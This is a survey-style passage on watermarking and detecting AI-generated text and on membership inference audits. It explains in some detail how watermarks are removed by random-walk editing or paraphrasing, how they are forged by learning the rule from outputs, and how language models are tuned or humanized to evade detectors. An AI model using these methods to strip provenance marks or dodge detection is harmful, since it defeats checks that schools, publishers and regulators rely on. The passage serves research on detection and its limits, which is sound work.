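Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. An unmarked text would contain about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so this text's z-score, the number of standard deviations above that average, is about 4.2. Fewer than 2 unmarked texts in 100,000 would score that high. If someone rewrites the text and 112 green tokens remain, z falls to about 1.7, which about 5% of unmarked texts reach. A detector that allows 0.1% false alarms needs a z of about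 3.1, or 122 green tokens, so it would miss the rewritten text.

An attacker can weaken the watermark by replacing only some of the text. A replacement token is green about half the time, so on average it adds nothing to the surplus. Replacing a token also changes the split for the next one, so a token contributes to the surplus only if it and the token before it are both unchanged. An attacker who replaces tokens at random has to change about 37% of them to shrink the surplus from 30 to 12, or about 20% if each split depends on the three previous tokens.

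Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts, because the surplus grows in proportion to length while chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of length. The same rewriting of an 800-token text would leave z at about 3.4, and the detector would still flag the text.

Rewriting the text weakens this test, even though no part of the test is learned, because the detector measures word choices and most content can be expressed in different words.

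### A random walk among good answers

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argued that a better design cannot fully solve this problem. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to withstand a specified set of changes, such as edits to a tenth of the words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities, even when the key and the detector stay secret.

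The attack requires two oracles. A quality oracle scores how well a text answers the prompt. A perturbation oracle makes a small random change to the text and has a reasonable chance of leaving it at least as good. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. For example, a student who asked a chatbot for an essay can hand in any essay that would get the same grade.

The attacker starts from the marked text and repeatedly makes a random change, keeping the new version only if its quality is no lower than the original's. This produces a random walk among good answers. The theorem assumes that the walk mixes, meaning that after enough steps the chance of being at any particular answer no longer depends on the starting point.

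Neither oracle uses the secret key, so once the walk has mixed, the final text has no connection to the key. The detector therefore flags it only at its false-alarm rate. Any usable detector has a low false-alarm rate, so it will almost always miss the text.

In the main version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with probability

about (1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

and the number of changes it has to try is proportional to the mixing time divided by the chance that a change preserves quality. With 10% false alarms, that is a 45% success rate. The factor of a half is there because this version only assumes mixing among answers of at least median quality. If the walk also mixes among poorer answers, the success rate approaches 90%.

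Zhang and colleagues defended the quality oracle by arguing that judging an answer is no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could serve as its own judge. On perturbation, they pointed out that a watermark also needs many good answers to choose among. The attack fails on a prompt with a single correct answer, but such a prompt leaves no room for a watermark either. This reply is good but incomplete, because mixing requires more than many good answers. Small steps have to connect them without quality dropping below the starting level, and the walk has to spread across them in a reasonable time.

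They tested the attack on 200-token news texts written by Llama-2-7B, a small model. A weaker model refilled short gaps in the text, and a model trained on human preferences rejected poor results, with help from GPT-3.5. The average z-score for the KGW watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6. The attack also removed two other text watermarks and two image watermarks. GPT-4 compared the texts from before and after the attack and preferred the originals only slightly. The weaker model could not have written such texts alone, since GPT-4 judged all 40 of its unaided attempts much worse. However, the quality comparison covered only texts on which the attack had succeeded, and it relied on a language model as the judge.

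### Testing the assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on longer texts from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. To test mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and had a language model identify which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would have been right only about half the time. The walks ran for up to 1,000 steps when each step changed a word and 100 when each step rewrote the document. In 4,555 tests, Llama-3.1-70B identified the source 98.8% of the time, and two other models identified it in all the remaining cases.

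They also collected 795 human judgments of whether edits preserved quality and compared automatic judges against them. The highest F1 score was 77%. F1 combines how often a classifier's positive verdicts are right with what share of the actual positives it finds. The best judge cost too much to run at every step, so the attacks used one that scored 70%.

The attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average. People reviewed a sample of these successes and found that about 40% had kept their quality, which put the success rate at roughly 10%. But that rate is an average over seven editing methods, some of which hardly ever worked, and an attacker would choose a good one. The table shows the method that did best against each watermark after human review. SIR and Adaptive are watermark designs that take the meaning of the preceding text into account.

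| Watermark | Most successful edits | Watermark removed | Removed with quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Short spans of words | 32% | 23% |
| SIR | One sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
| Adaptive | Whole document | 45% | 18% |

These estimates are rough, because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination.

The tracing test also requires more change than an attacker needs to make. A rewritten story can lose the word choices that the key favoured and still be traceable to its source by its plot. This evidently happened with SIR, where sentence edits removed the mark from three quarters of the texts but left all of them traceable. Slow mixing means the theorem no longer guarantees that the attack will work, but it doesn't show that the watermark survives.

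Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small steps connect all good answers. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* might both be excellent answers to a request for a story, but most blends of the two would be muddled. If good answers form separate islands, a walk that never accepts a drop in quality can't leave the island it starts on.

These results are consistent with the theorem. It rules out a watermark that resists every attacker with the two abilities, and the experiments show that attackers using the tools of early 2025 only partly had them. One of the document-rewriting methods took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps. Better editors and judges would bring real attackers closer to those the theorem assumes, as Zhang and colleagues predicted.

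An attacker can also remove a mark with less work than a random walk takes, by having another model rewrite the whole text at once. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that one paraphrasing attack removes almost 100% of token-level marks such as KGW. Marks at the level of meaning survive paraphrasing better but take more computation to produce. Recent designers mostly limit the robustness they claim. *VOW* (2026) tested its watermark against several attacks, including rewriting by GPT-5.6 Luna, and concluded that detection works only for relatively intact text. *Look It Up* (2026) allows its attacker to change 10% of the tokens, arguing that anyone able to rewrite a text thoroughly could have generated an unmarked one instead. This is a fair point about what watermarks can achieve, but it means giving up on stopping a determined attacker. *Semantic Watermarking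 with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) treats robustness as a frontier over kinds of attack and levels of effort, so a result at one level doesn't carry over to a higher one.

### Learning the rule from the outputs

KGW's outputs also reveal information about its key, because green tokens follow a given word more often than they would in unmarked text. Anyone who collects enough outputs can measure the difference. Jovanović and colleagues automated this by gathering 30,000 responses from a watermarked model, comparing the word frequencies with those of an unmarked model, and scoring each token by how likely it was to be green in a given context. The attacker needs no access to the detector, and the queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices.

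An attacker can use the scores both to forge the watermark and to evade detection. If the attacker's own model favours high-scoring tokens, its text acquires the watermark. Against a variant of KGW that researchers had considered safe, over 80% of one attacking model's forgeries were of good quality and passed as marked, at a threshold that allows 0.1% false alarms. An attacker could also put the mark on answers to harmful requests that the watermarked model refused, making its developer look responsible.

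If a paraphrasing model avoids the high-scoring tokens instead, it removes the mark. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, a paraphraser using the scores succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with at most 3% for an ordinary paraphraser against the same variant. Making the split depend on more of the preceding words makes the rule harder to learn but the mark easier to remove. Once an attacker has learned the rule, designers can no longer gain much by trading one weakness for the other, as they had thought they could. All of these models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers knew of no text watermark in public use at the time.

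Robustness allows another kind of forgery, which requires no knowledge of the rule. A mark that survives light editing remains when someone changes a few words of a genuine AI answer to make it false or offensive. The survey cites a result by Pang and colleagues that robust watermarks are inherently open to forgery. A digital signature doesn't have this problem, because it stops matching after any change.

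### Watermarks with cryptographic proofs

An attacker can learn KGW's rule because marked text differs measurably from unmarked text. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark without this difference. The model first writes normally until its choices contain enough randomness. The scheme then uses that text and a secret key to generate the numbers that pick the remaining words. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, so the model's word frequencies don't change. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words match them.

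Christ and colleagues proved that their watermark has three properties. Undetectability means that no feasible computation can tell the marked model from the original without the key, however many prompts the user tries. Soundness means that text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of setting off the detector. Completeness means that the detector almost always flags a marked output if the output was unpredictable enough. They measure unpredictability as −log₂ of the probability that the model would produce that exact text, so a hundred choices between two equally likely words count as 100 bits. The proofs rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

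The scheme offers little protection against editing, because the detector needs an unbroken stretch of the original text in which enough different wordings were possible. A user could ask the model to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis, which would leave no such stretch.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, made undetectable watermarks more robust to edits. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols change. Without the key, the output of their codes looks like random bits. The model uses a fresh codeword in place of the random numbers it would use to pick words, so the text carries a noisy copy of that codeword. The detector corrects the errors and recognises the code. In the simplified setting where every token is a single bit, the detector still works on a long enough text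 after any fixed share of its tokens is deleted at random, or any fixed share below half is replaced at random. The proof of undetectability assumes that finding a hidden pattern in noisy equations is hard. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) extends robustness from random edits to any pattern of edits below a set rate, if the underlying code has a corresponding property.

These proofs come closer to the standard of digital signatures than anything known about a trained image decoder. They limit false alarms on all text written without reference to the key, but they limit misses only for edits within a stated bound. A thorough paraphrase exceeds that bound, so these are weak watermarks in Zhang and colleagues' sense. Undetectability prevents an attacker from learning the rule by comparing word frequencies, but not from altering a few words of a genuine output.

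Christ and colleagues proved that undetectability makes complete protection impossible. Suppose a user can specify how the model's answer begins, and asks for only one token. That token must have the same odds as in the unmarked model, or the user could detect the watermark by asking repeatedly. The user then adds the token to the prompt, asks for the next one, and continues to the end. Every token follows the unmarked odds, so the whole text does too. The theorem holds regardless of cost, but Christ and colleagues thought the attack impractical because, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, it would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token text from $0.48 to about $960.

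### The EU's marking rules and Claude's watermark

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that offer AI systems in the EU to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-readable form, with a transition period for systems launched earlier. A code of practice sets out how to comply. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the code had about 190 signatories, including Anthropic.

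The duty to mark AI-generated text is separate from the duty to tell readers that AI generated it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says disclosure is generally mandatory only when someone publishes the text to inform the public on certain matters of public interest. Even then, disclosure is not required if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Much AI-written text will therefore carry a mark but no visible label.

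Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, the text counterpart of Google's image watermark. According to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), Google has marked Gemini's text with it since 2024. To choose among plausible next words, the model uses a key and the last few words instead of an ordinary random number. Anthropic reports no practical effect on quality and traces the approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Christ and colleagues understood Aaronson's scheme to be undetectable only while no two outputs share a long enough run of words, a weaker guarantee than their own. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's exact settings, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the mark would resist forgery.

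Anthropic acknowledges that its text watermark has limits. The detector can estimate only whether Claude was involved in a text, not whether a person or another company's AI wrote it. It works poorly on short passages, and on facts and code, where the model has few choices. A complete rewrite removes the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the mark may be unreliable in six older models when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly they pick words.

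A correct detection can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own drafts could end up with marked documents. Light proofreading is unlikely to leave a mark, since Claude chooses too few of the words. But a translation carries the full mark, because Claude chooses every word. A school or publisher that treats the mark as proof of AI authorship would then wrongly accuse people who wrote the original themselves.

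Removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the most popular one. The Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer built it in about five hours, and it soon had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The tool strips hidden characters and metadata, then rewrites the text. Claude's text watermark has no hidden characters, so only the rewriting can affect it. The tool doesn't guarantee that the mark is gone, and its users had no public detector to check with. The first version may not have had any marked text to work on, since Anthropic still referred to "future Claude models" in its explanation of August 14.

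By early December the watermark covered most of the Claude models on offer, and the detector was still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools can apply to use it, as can some companies that have to check their own output. Keeping the detector private slows attackers down. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, 26% of the attacks ended with the mark removed, but 36% had removed it at some point, and an attacker who could query the detector would have known when to stop. Anthropic plans to widen access over time, which will weaken this protection.

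## AI-text detectors

A watermark identifies text only if the model's developer added one, and only for someone who can use the watermark detector. Anyone can run an open-weight model that adds no watermark. AI-text detectors work without the developer's cooperation because they measure only how closely the words resemble machine writing.

### Classifiers and predictability scores

Some detectors are classifiers made by training a language model to tell human texts from machine texts. OpenAI released one in January 2023, trained on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topic. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of the machine texts in a hard English test set and flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if half the texts a teacher checked were machine-written, about a quarter of the flagged texts would be human. OpenAI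 warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and that people could edit text to evade it. It withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

Other detectors measure how well a language model predicts a text. They use log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, and their average is 1.15. Language models mostly generate likely tokens, so their text tends to have a lower log-perplexity than human text.

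An odd prompt can spoil this test, because the detector doesn't see the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a GPT-4 text about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average even for human text. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two closely related models:

score = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity

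Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another at each point in the text. An unusual subject raises both. The capybara text scored 0.73, which implies a cross-perplexity of about 3.0. This is below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars classifies the text as machine-written. Hans and colleagues reported that it detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false positive rate of 0.01%.

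DetectGPT, by Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model refills about 15% of the words, and the detector computes

d = log p(text) − average log p(altered copies)

where p is the probability under the suspected model. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of p, so most changes make it less likely. Changes to human text can move p either way. On fake news articles from a 20-billion-parameter model, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind.

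### False alarms on second-language writers

People can also write predictably. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of them, and all seven flagged 18. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, probably because people writing in a second language rely on a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average flag rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI-written wording.

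Schnell also describes a study with the opposite result, in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no disadvantage for non-native writers. The two studies are compatible because Jiang and colleagues developed and tested their detectors on one standardised kind of essay, while Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose tools on writing that may have been unlike the human text the tools were built on. Neither study is a reliable guide to the error rates of current products.

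### The total-variation bound

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued that any detector would become less reliable as models improve. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

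The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so

catch rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

The catch rate also can't exceed 1. Taking the area under this limit over all false-alarm rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector could catch more than 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as language models learned to imitate people better, and noted that an adversary could train a model to reduce it.

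Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound applies to a single text. If a detector sees n independent texts from the same source, the TV between the human and machine distributions of such collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single text. Suppose a detector flags 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, which is possible with a TV of 0.2. A majority vote over 25 texts from one source is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 texts about 98%.

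Longer texts help for the same reason, but they help less if later passages mostly repeat the patterns of earlier ones. The reply works well for a social media account with thousands of posts, but is less useful for a student who hands in six essays a year and had a chatbot write one of them.

Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between human text and the output of real models. Sadasivan and colleagues called it extremely challenging to estimate, and their evidence that it shrinks as models improve came from artificial data and versions of GPT-2. Mitchell and colleagues doubted the trend because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models. They suggested that training on human preferences may weaken the link between a model's ability and its likeness to human text. That seems plausible, since this training rewards answers people rate highly rather than answers that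 read like an average person's writing.

The inequality also means that the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text is at least a detector's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. If a detector catches 97% of a model's texts and flags almost no human ones, the TV for those texts is at least about 0.97. Good detectors are therefore evidence that the two distributions are still far apart, and the bound can't show that detecting ordinary chatbot text is hopeless.

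Schnell points out that neither human writing nor machine writing has a single distribution. Every prompt, model and rewriting tool produces a different machine distribution, and an adversary can look for one close to human text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that a detector's designer can sample AI systems freely but usually has to judge a student without a profile of how that student writes.

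### Paraphrasing and tuning against the detector

Paraphrasing works against these detectors, as it does against text watermarks, because both kinds of test score word choice. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser, DIPPER, and trained it on pairs of English translations of the same novels. They rewrote 300-token texts once each, without checking the results against any detector. At a 1% false-alarm rate, DetectGPT's detection rate for GPT-2 text fell from 70.3% to 4.6%. The rate for OpenAI's classifier, already low at 21.6%, fell to 14.8%. Even before paraphrasing, DetectGPT detected just 14.3% of texts from a larger model, OPT-13B.

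Krishna and colleagues proposed that AI companies store everything their models write and search this database for passages with a similar meaning. With 15 million stored texts, the search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts. The total-variation bound doesn't limit this search, because the database records what the model actually wrote. But Sadasivan and colleagues cut the detection rate of such a search to below about 60% by paraphrasing five times. They also showed that a malicious teacher could frame a student by asking the chatbot to paraphrase the student's essay. The company would store the paraphrase, and the search would then match the student's original to it.

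*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such weaknesses were general by running 12 detectors on a benchmark of over 6 million machine-generated texts. The benchmark covers 11 models, 8 kinds of writing and 11 attacks. The attacks easily fooled the detectors, but so did ordinary changes in how the text was generated, such as a different way of sampling tokens, a penalty on repetition or a model new to the detector.

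An attack can leave detectable traces. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) re-tested nine detectors in October and found that DIPPER now raised the AUROC of five, apparently because its style is recognisable. Yet all nine caught fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold. For Binoculars, AUROC rose by 0.081 while the catch rate fell from 74% to 68%. A school using a detector at its default setting would see only the lower catch rate. Simple character edits did the most damage. Invisible characters reduced one older classifier's catch rate to zero, although a detector's developer can presumably strip them out before scoring.

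An attacker can also train the writing model to evade a detector. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B write two continuations of each prompt, then trained it to prefer the one a detector scored as more human. In under a day, this cut the AUROC of OpenAI's older RoBERTa-large classifier from 0.84 to 0.63, with little loss of fluency. Training against the commercial detector Originality.ai reduced its AUROC from 0.99 to 0.62.

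An attacker doesn't need access to the target detector. A model trained only against OpenAI's public classifier reduced Originality.ai's AUROC to 0.69, probably because the two detectors are built similarly. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports the same weakness with newer open models. One detector's detection rate, at a 5% false-positive rate, fell from 99% to below 20%.

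### Pangram, expert readers and traces of style

The best commercial detectors perform much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared several detectors at thresholds that capped the false-alarm rate. Only Pangram, a trained classifier, kept false alarms under 0.5% without losing accuracy. Its error rates also stayed low on AI text rewritten by StealthGPT, a commercial tool for evading detectors. The test used 1,992 human passages of six types, from restaurant reviews to novels, and matching texts from four leading models, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. The open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human texts, according to the BFI research brief on the study.

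*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 200 human texts and 200 from recent frontier models. Both classified all 400 correctly, but nobody had disguised the AI texts. With 200 texts of each kind, the true error rates could be as high as about 1.5%. The human texts came from RAID, which has been public since 2024, so the detectors' developers may have seen them.

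Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, compared detectors with human readers on texts that included disguised ones. They hired five people who often use chatbots for writing and gave them 300 articles, half of them machine-written. The readers' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300. The table gives the share of machine-written articles caught, out of 30 per cell. The articles in the "humanized" column came from OpenAI's o1-pro, which was prompted to avoid typical signs of AI writing.

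| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized | False alarms overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% | 1.3% |

The experts looked for overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", formulaic structure, and vague, optimistic conclusions. Individual experts were less reliable than the panel. One caught none of the humanized articles, and another flagged 23% of the human-written articles in the same batch. People who rarely used chatbots for writing did little better than guessing but were confident in their answers. A panel of five experts cost $10 per article, which is affordable for a disputed case but not for every essay at a university.

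Style may be harder to disguise than predictability. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) based their detector on a network trained to recognise when two texts share an author, whatever their topic. The detector compares a text with 100 samples from the suspected model. The researchers then tuned a model to evade detection, as Nicks and colleagues had. Tuning against Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, cut that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, but the style detector's only from 0.97 to 0.96. Tuning directly against the style detector also left its AUROC at 0.96.

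They then reasoned that an attacker has to imitate a particular person, so they trained a paraphraser to copy an author's style from 16 samples and to fool a classifier trained on the paraphraser's output. On single documents, it evaded all nine detectors they tested, including those based on style. Detection recovered when they averaged scores over multiple documents, as Chakraborty and colleagues' theory predicts. Five blog posts were enough, but on Reddit comments, which the paraphraser had trained on, the attack kept working until they averaged about 50.

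### Humanizers

Few students would train their own paraphraser, but they can pay for a "humanizer", a service that rewrites AI text to get past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested one of these, Undetectable AI, on AI versions of 642 published scientific abstracts. Gemini 3 Flash polished each abstract in two ways and wrote a new one from the article. Pangram missed under 3% of the newly written abstracts and GPTZero missed about 15%. After Undetectable AI rewrote all the AI versions, both detectors missed at least 96%.

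In October 2026 the same humanizer did badly. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial humanizers on 33 AI texts and scores the results with seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of the 11. Nine of the other tools scored between 60% and 96%. The two studies used different texts, and probably different settings and versions, so it isn't clear whether the detectors had become better at detecting this humanizer's output. If they had, its customers could have switched to another humanizer.

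Humanizers also damage the text. In the leaderboard's texts, 10 of the 11 tools changed or dropped a number or a name in at least 20% of the documents that contained one. Such errors would matter to a newspaper, though they may not matter to a cheating student. Wang and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a tool evades detectors and how many facts it alters.

They also tested detectors on 92 passages from US government agencies, using the human original of each, an AI rewrite in stereotypical chatbot prose, and versions of that rewrite from an open humanizer. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.69 on the humanized versions. On the rewrites by 2026 models, before any humanizing, their AUROCs were 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the human originals as more machine-like. Official prose may be unusually predictable, and the rewriting prompt was unusual too,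 but these results are far worse than those Binoculars had in 2024.

A general-purpose decision model, Jev, did much better when Wang and colleagues simply asked it who had produced the text. Its AUROC on the humanized versions was 0.86, and it caught 57% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. At its natural threshold of 0.5, it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI. The humanizer had not been tuned against Jev, so 0.86 is best read as its performance against attackers who are not targeting it.

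### Accusing a named person

How much a false alarm matters depends on how people use the result. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram to estimate how much of the press is machine-written. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118, and in 108 of these Pangram flagged AI use and GPTZero did not. Researchers can allow for false alarms in an estimate for a whole industry, but an editor who confronts one reporter can't.

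Even at the 0.5% false-positive cap that only Pangram met, a university that checks 20,000 honest essays could wrongly flag 100. The rarer cheating is, the larger the share of flagged essays that are honest. Schnell explains that a score of "98% AI-generated" may be a share of sentences or a rescaled model score rather than the probability that the student cheated.

Karr and colleagues found no false alarms on the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots. But after Gemini polished human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose as well as correct the grammar, so the flags were correct in that a machine had changed the wording. But a university usually wants to know who did the thinking, which the wording doesn't reveal. With these tools, a student who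 openly polishes their own work is more likely to be flagged than one who runs a chatbot's essay through a good humanizer before submitting it.

Among unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues see a risk that detectors treat academic fields unequally. Theologians may also have used more AI, since neither detector flagged any of the older theology abstracts. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't compare native with non-native writers, so it doesn't show whether the bias that Liang and colleagues found persists in current products.

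Karr and colleagues advise universities to treat a flag as weak evidence and to look at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation before penalizing anyone. Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging several pieces of work together, which instructors often have. This reduces the risk from a single wrong score, but a writer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will score high every time. Students can also fake drafts with the same chatbot that wrote the essay, though a conversation in which the instructor picks the questions is harder to fake.

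## Membership inference audits

Authors and news publishers want to know whether developers trained models on their documents, and several have sued AI companies over it. The question also matters to people who ask a company to delete their data, and to researchers who suspect that a model has already seen their test questions. Searching the training data would answer it, but leading developers rarely publish theirs, so an auditor has to infer the answer from the model's behaviour.

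In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed that membership inference could work on classifiers trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between its training examples and new ones. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a patient's inclusion is itself sensitive. They saw membership inference as a threat to privacy, and researchers still call the tests attacks, even when an author runs one to look for evidence that a model was trained on their work.

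### What the loss would have been

The simple loss test takes a low loss as a sign of membership and applies one threshold to every document. It works badly because loss varies much more between documents than training changes it for any one document. A standard software licence has a low loss in almost any language model, and an experimental poem can have a high loss even in a model trained on it.

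Carlini and colleagues, who had shown how weak the simple test is, designed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) to correct for this. The auditor trains many reference models, built like the audited one, each on a random half of a large pool of documents. Any given document is then in the training data of about half of them. The auditor records the document's loss in both groups, fits a curve to each, and computes

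Λ = (likelihood of the audited model's loss if trained with the document) / (likelihood if trained without it)

Suppose the document's loss averages 2.0 in the reference models trained on it and 2.4 in the others, and that both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the audited model's loss is 1.9, Λ is about 20. Only 0.6% of models trained without the document would have a loss that low. For a software licence with averages of 1.88 and 1.90 and the same spread, a loss of 1.9 gives a Λ of about 1, which is no evidence either way. The simple test would treat the two documents alike because both have a loss of 1.9.

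LiRA works because the reference models trained without the document show what the loss would have been if the target model hadn't trained on it either. It usually requires training tens or hundreds of reference models, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

### Near-chance results on language models

Researchers looked for tests that needed less computation. Some compared a text's loss with how far a file-compression program could shrink it, and others looked only at the least predictable words. In 2023 two groups reported good results for tests that needed no reference models, with AUROCs of up to 0.88. To be certain that some documents were not in the training data, they chose ones that appeared after the developer had collected it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, counted at least ten later methods tested on the same or similar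 datasets.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) avoided the difference in dates by testing five methods on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, came with a random set of documents held back from training. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the best method had an AUROC of 0.558 and the simple loss test had 0.513. No method reached 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

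They gave two reasons. Language models train on so much text, usually for only about one pass, that a single document changes the model very little. New documents also often overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also appeared there, and for computer code the figure was 76.9%.

### Telling old documents from new ones

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) explained the earlier successes using "blind" tests, which never query the model. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset, the members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. Checking whether the latest date on a page was before 2023 caught 52.3% of the members at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best published attack, which did use the model, caught 43.2%.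 Blind tests beat the best published result on all eight datasets in the paper. The table shows the share of members caught in five of them.

| Dataset | What the blind test used | False-alarm rate | Best published attack | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Word counts | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Distinctive words and phrases | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier dates against one month | Years in the citations | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
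| Captioned images (LAION-MI) | Distinctive words and phrases in the captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | Single words | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Even papers from consecutive months differed in their text. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" (a model released in March) or a piece of template text from a conference with a March deadline.

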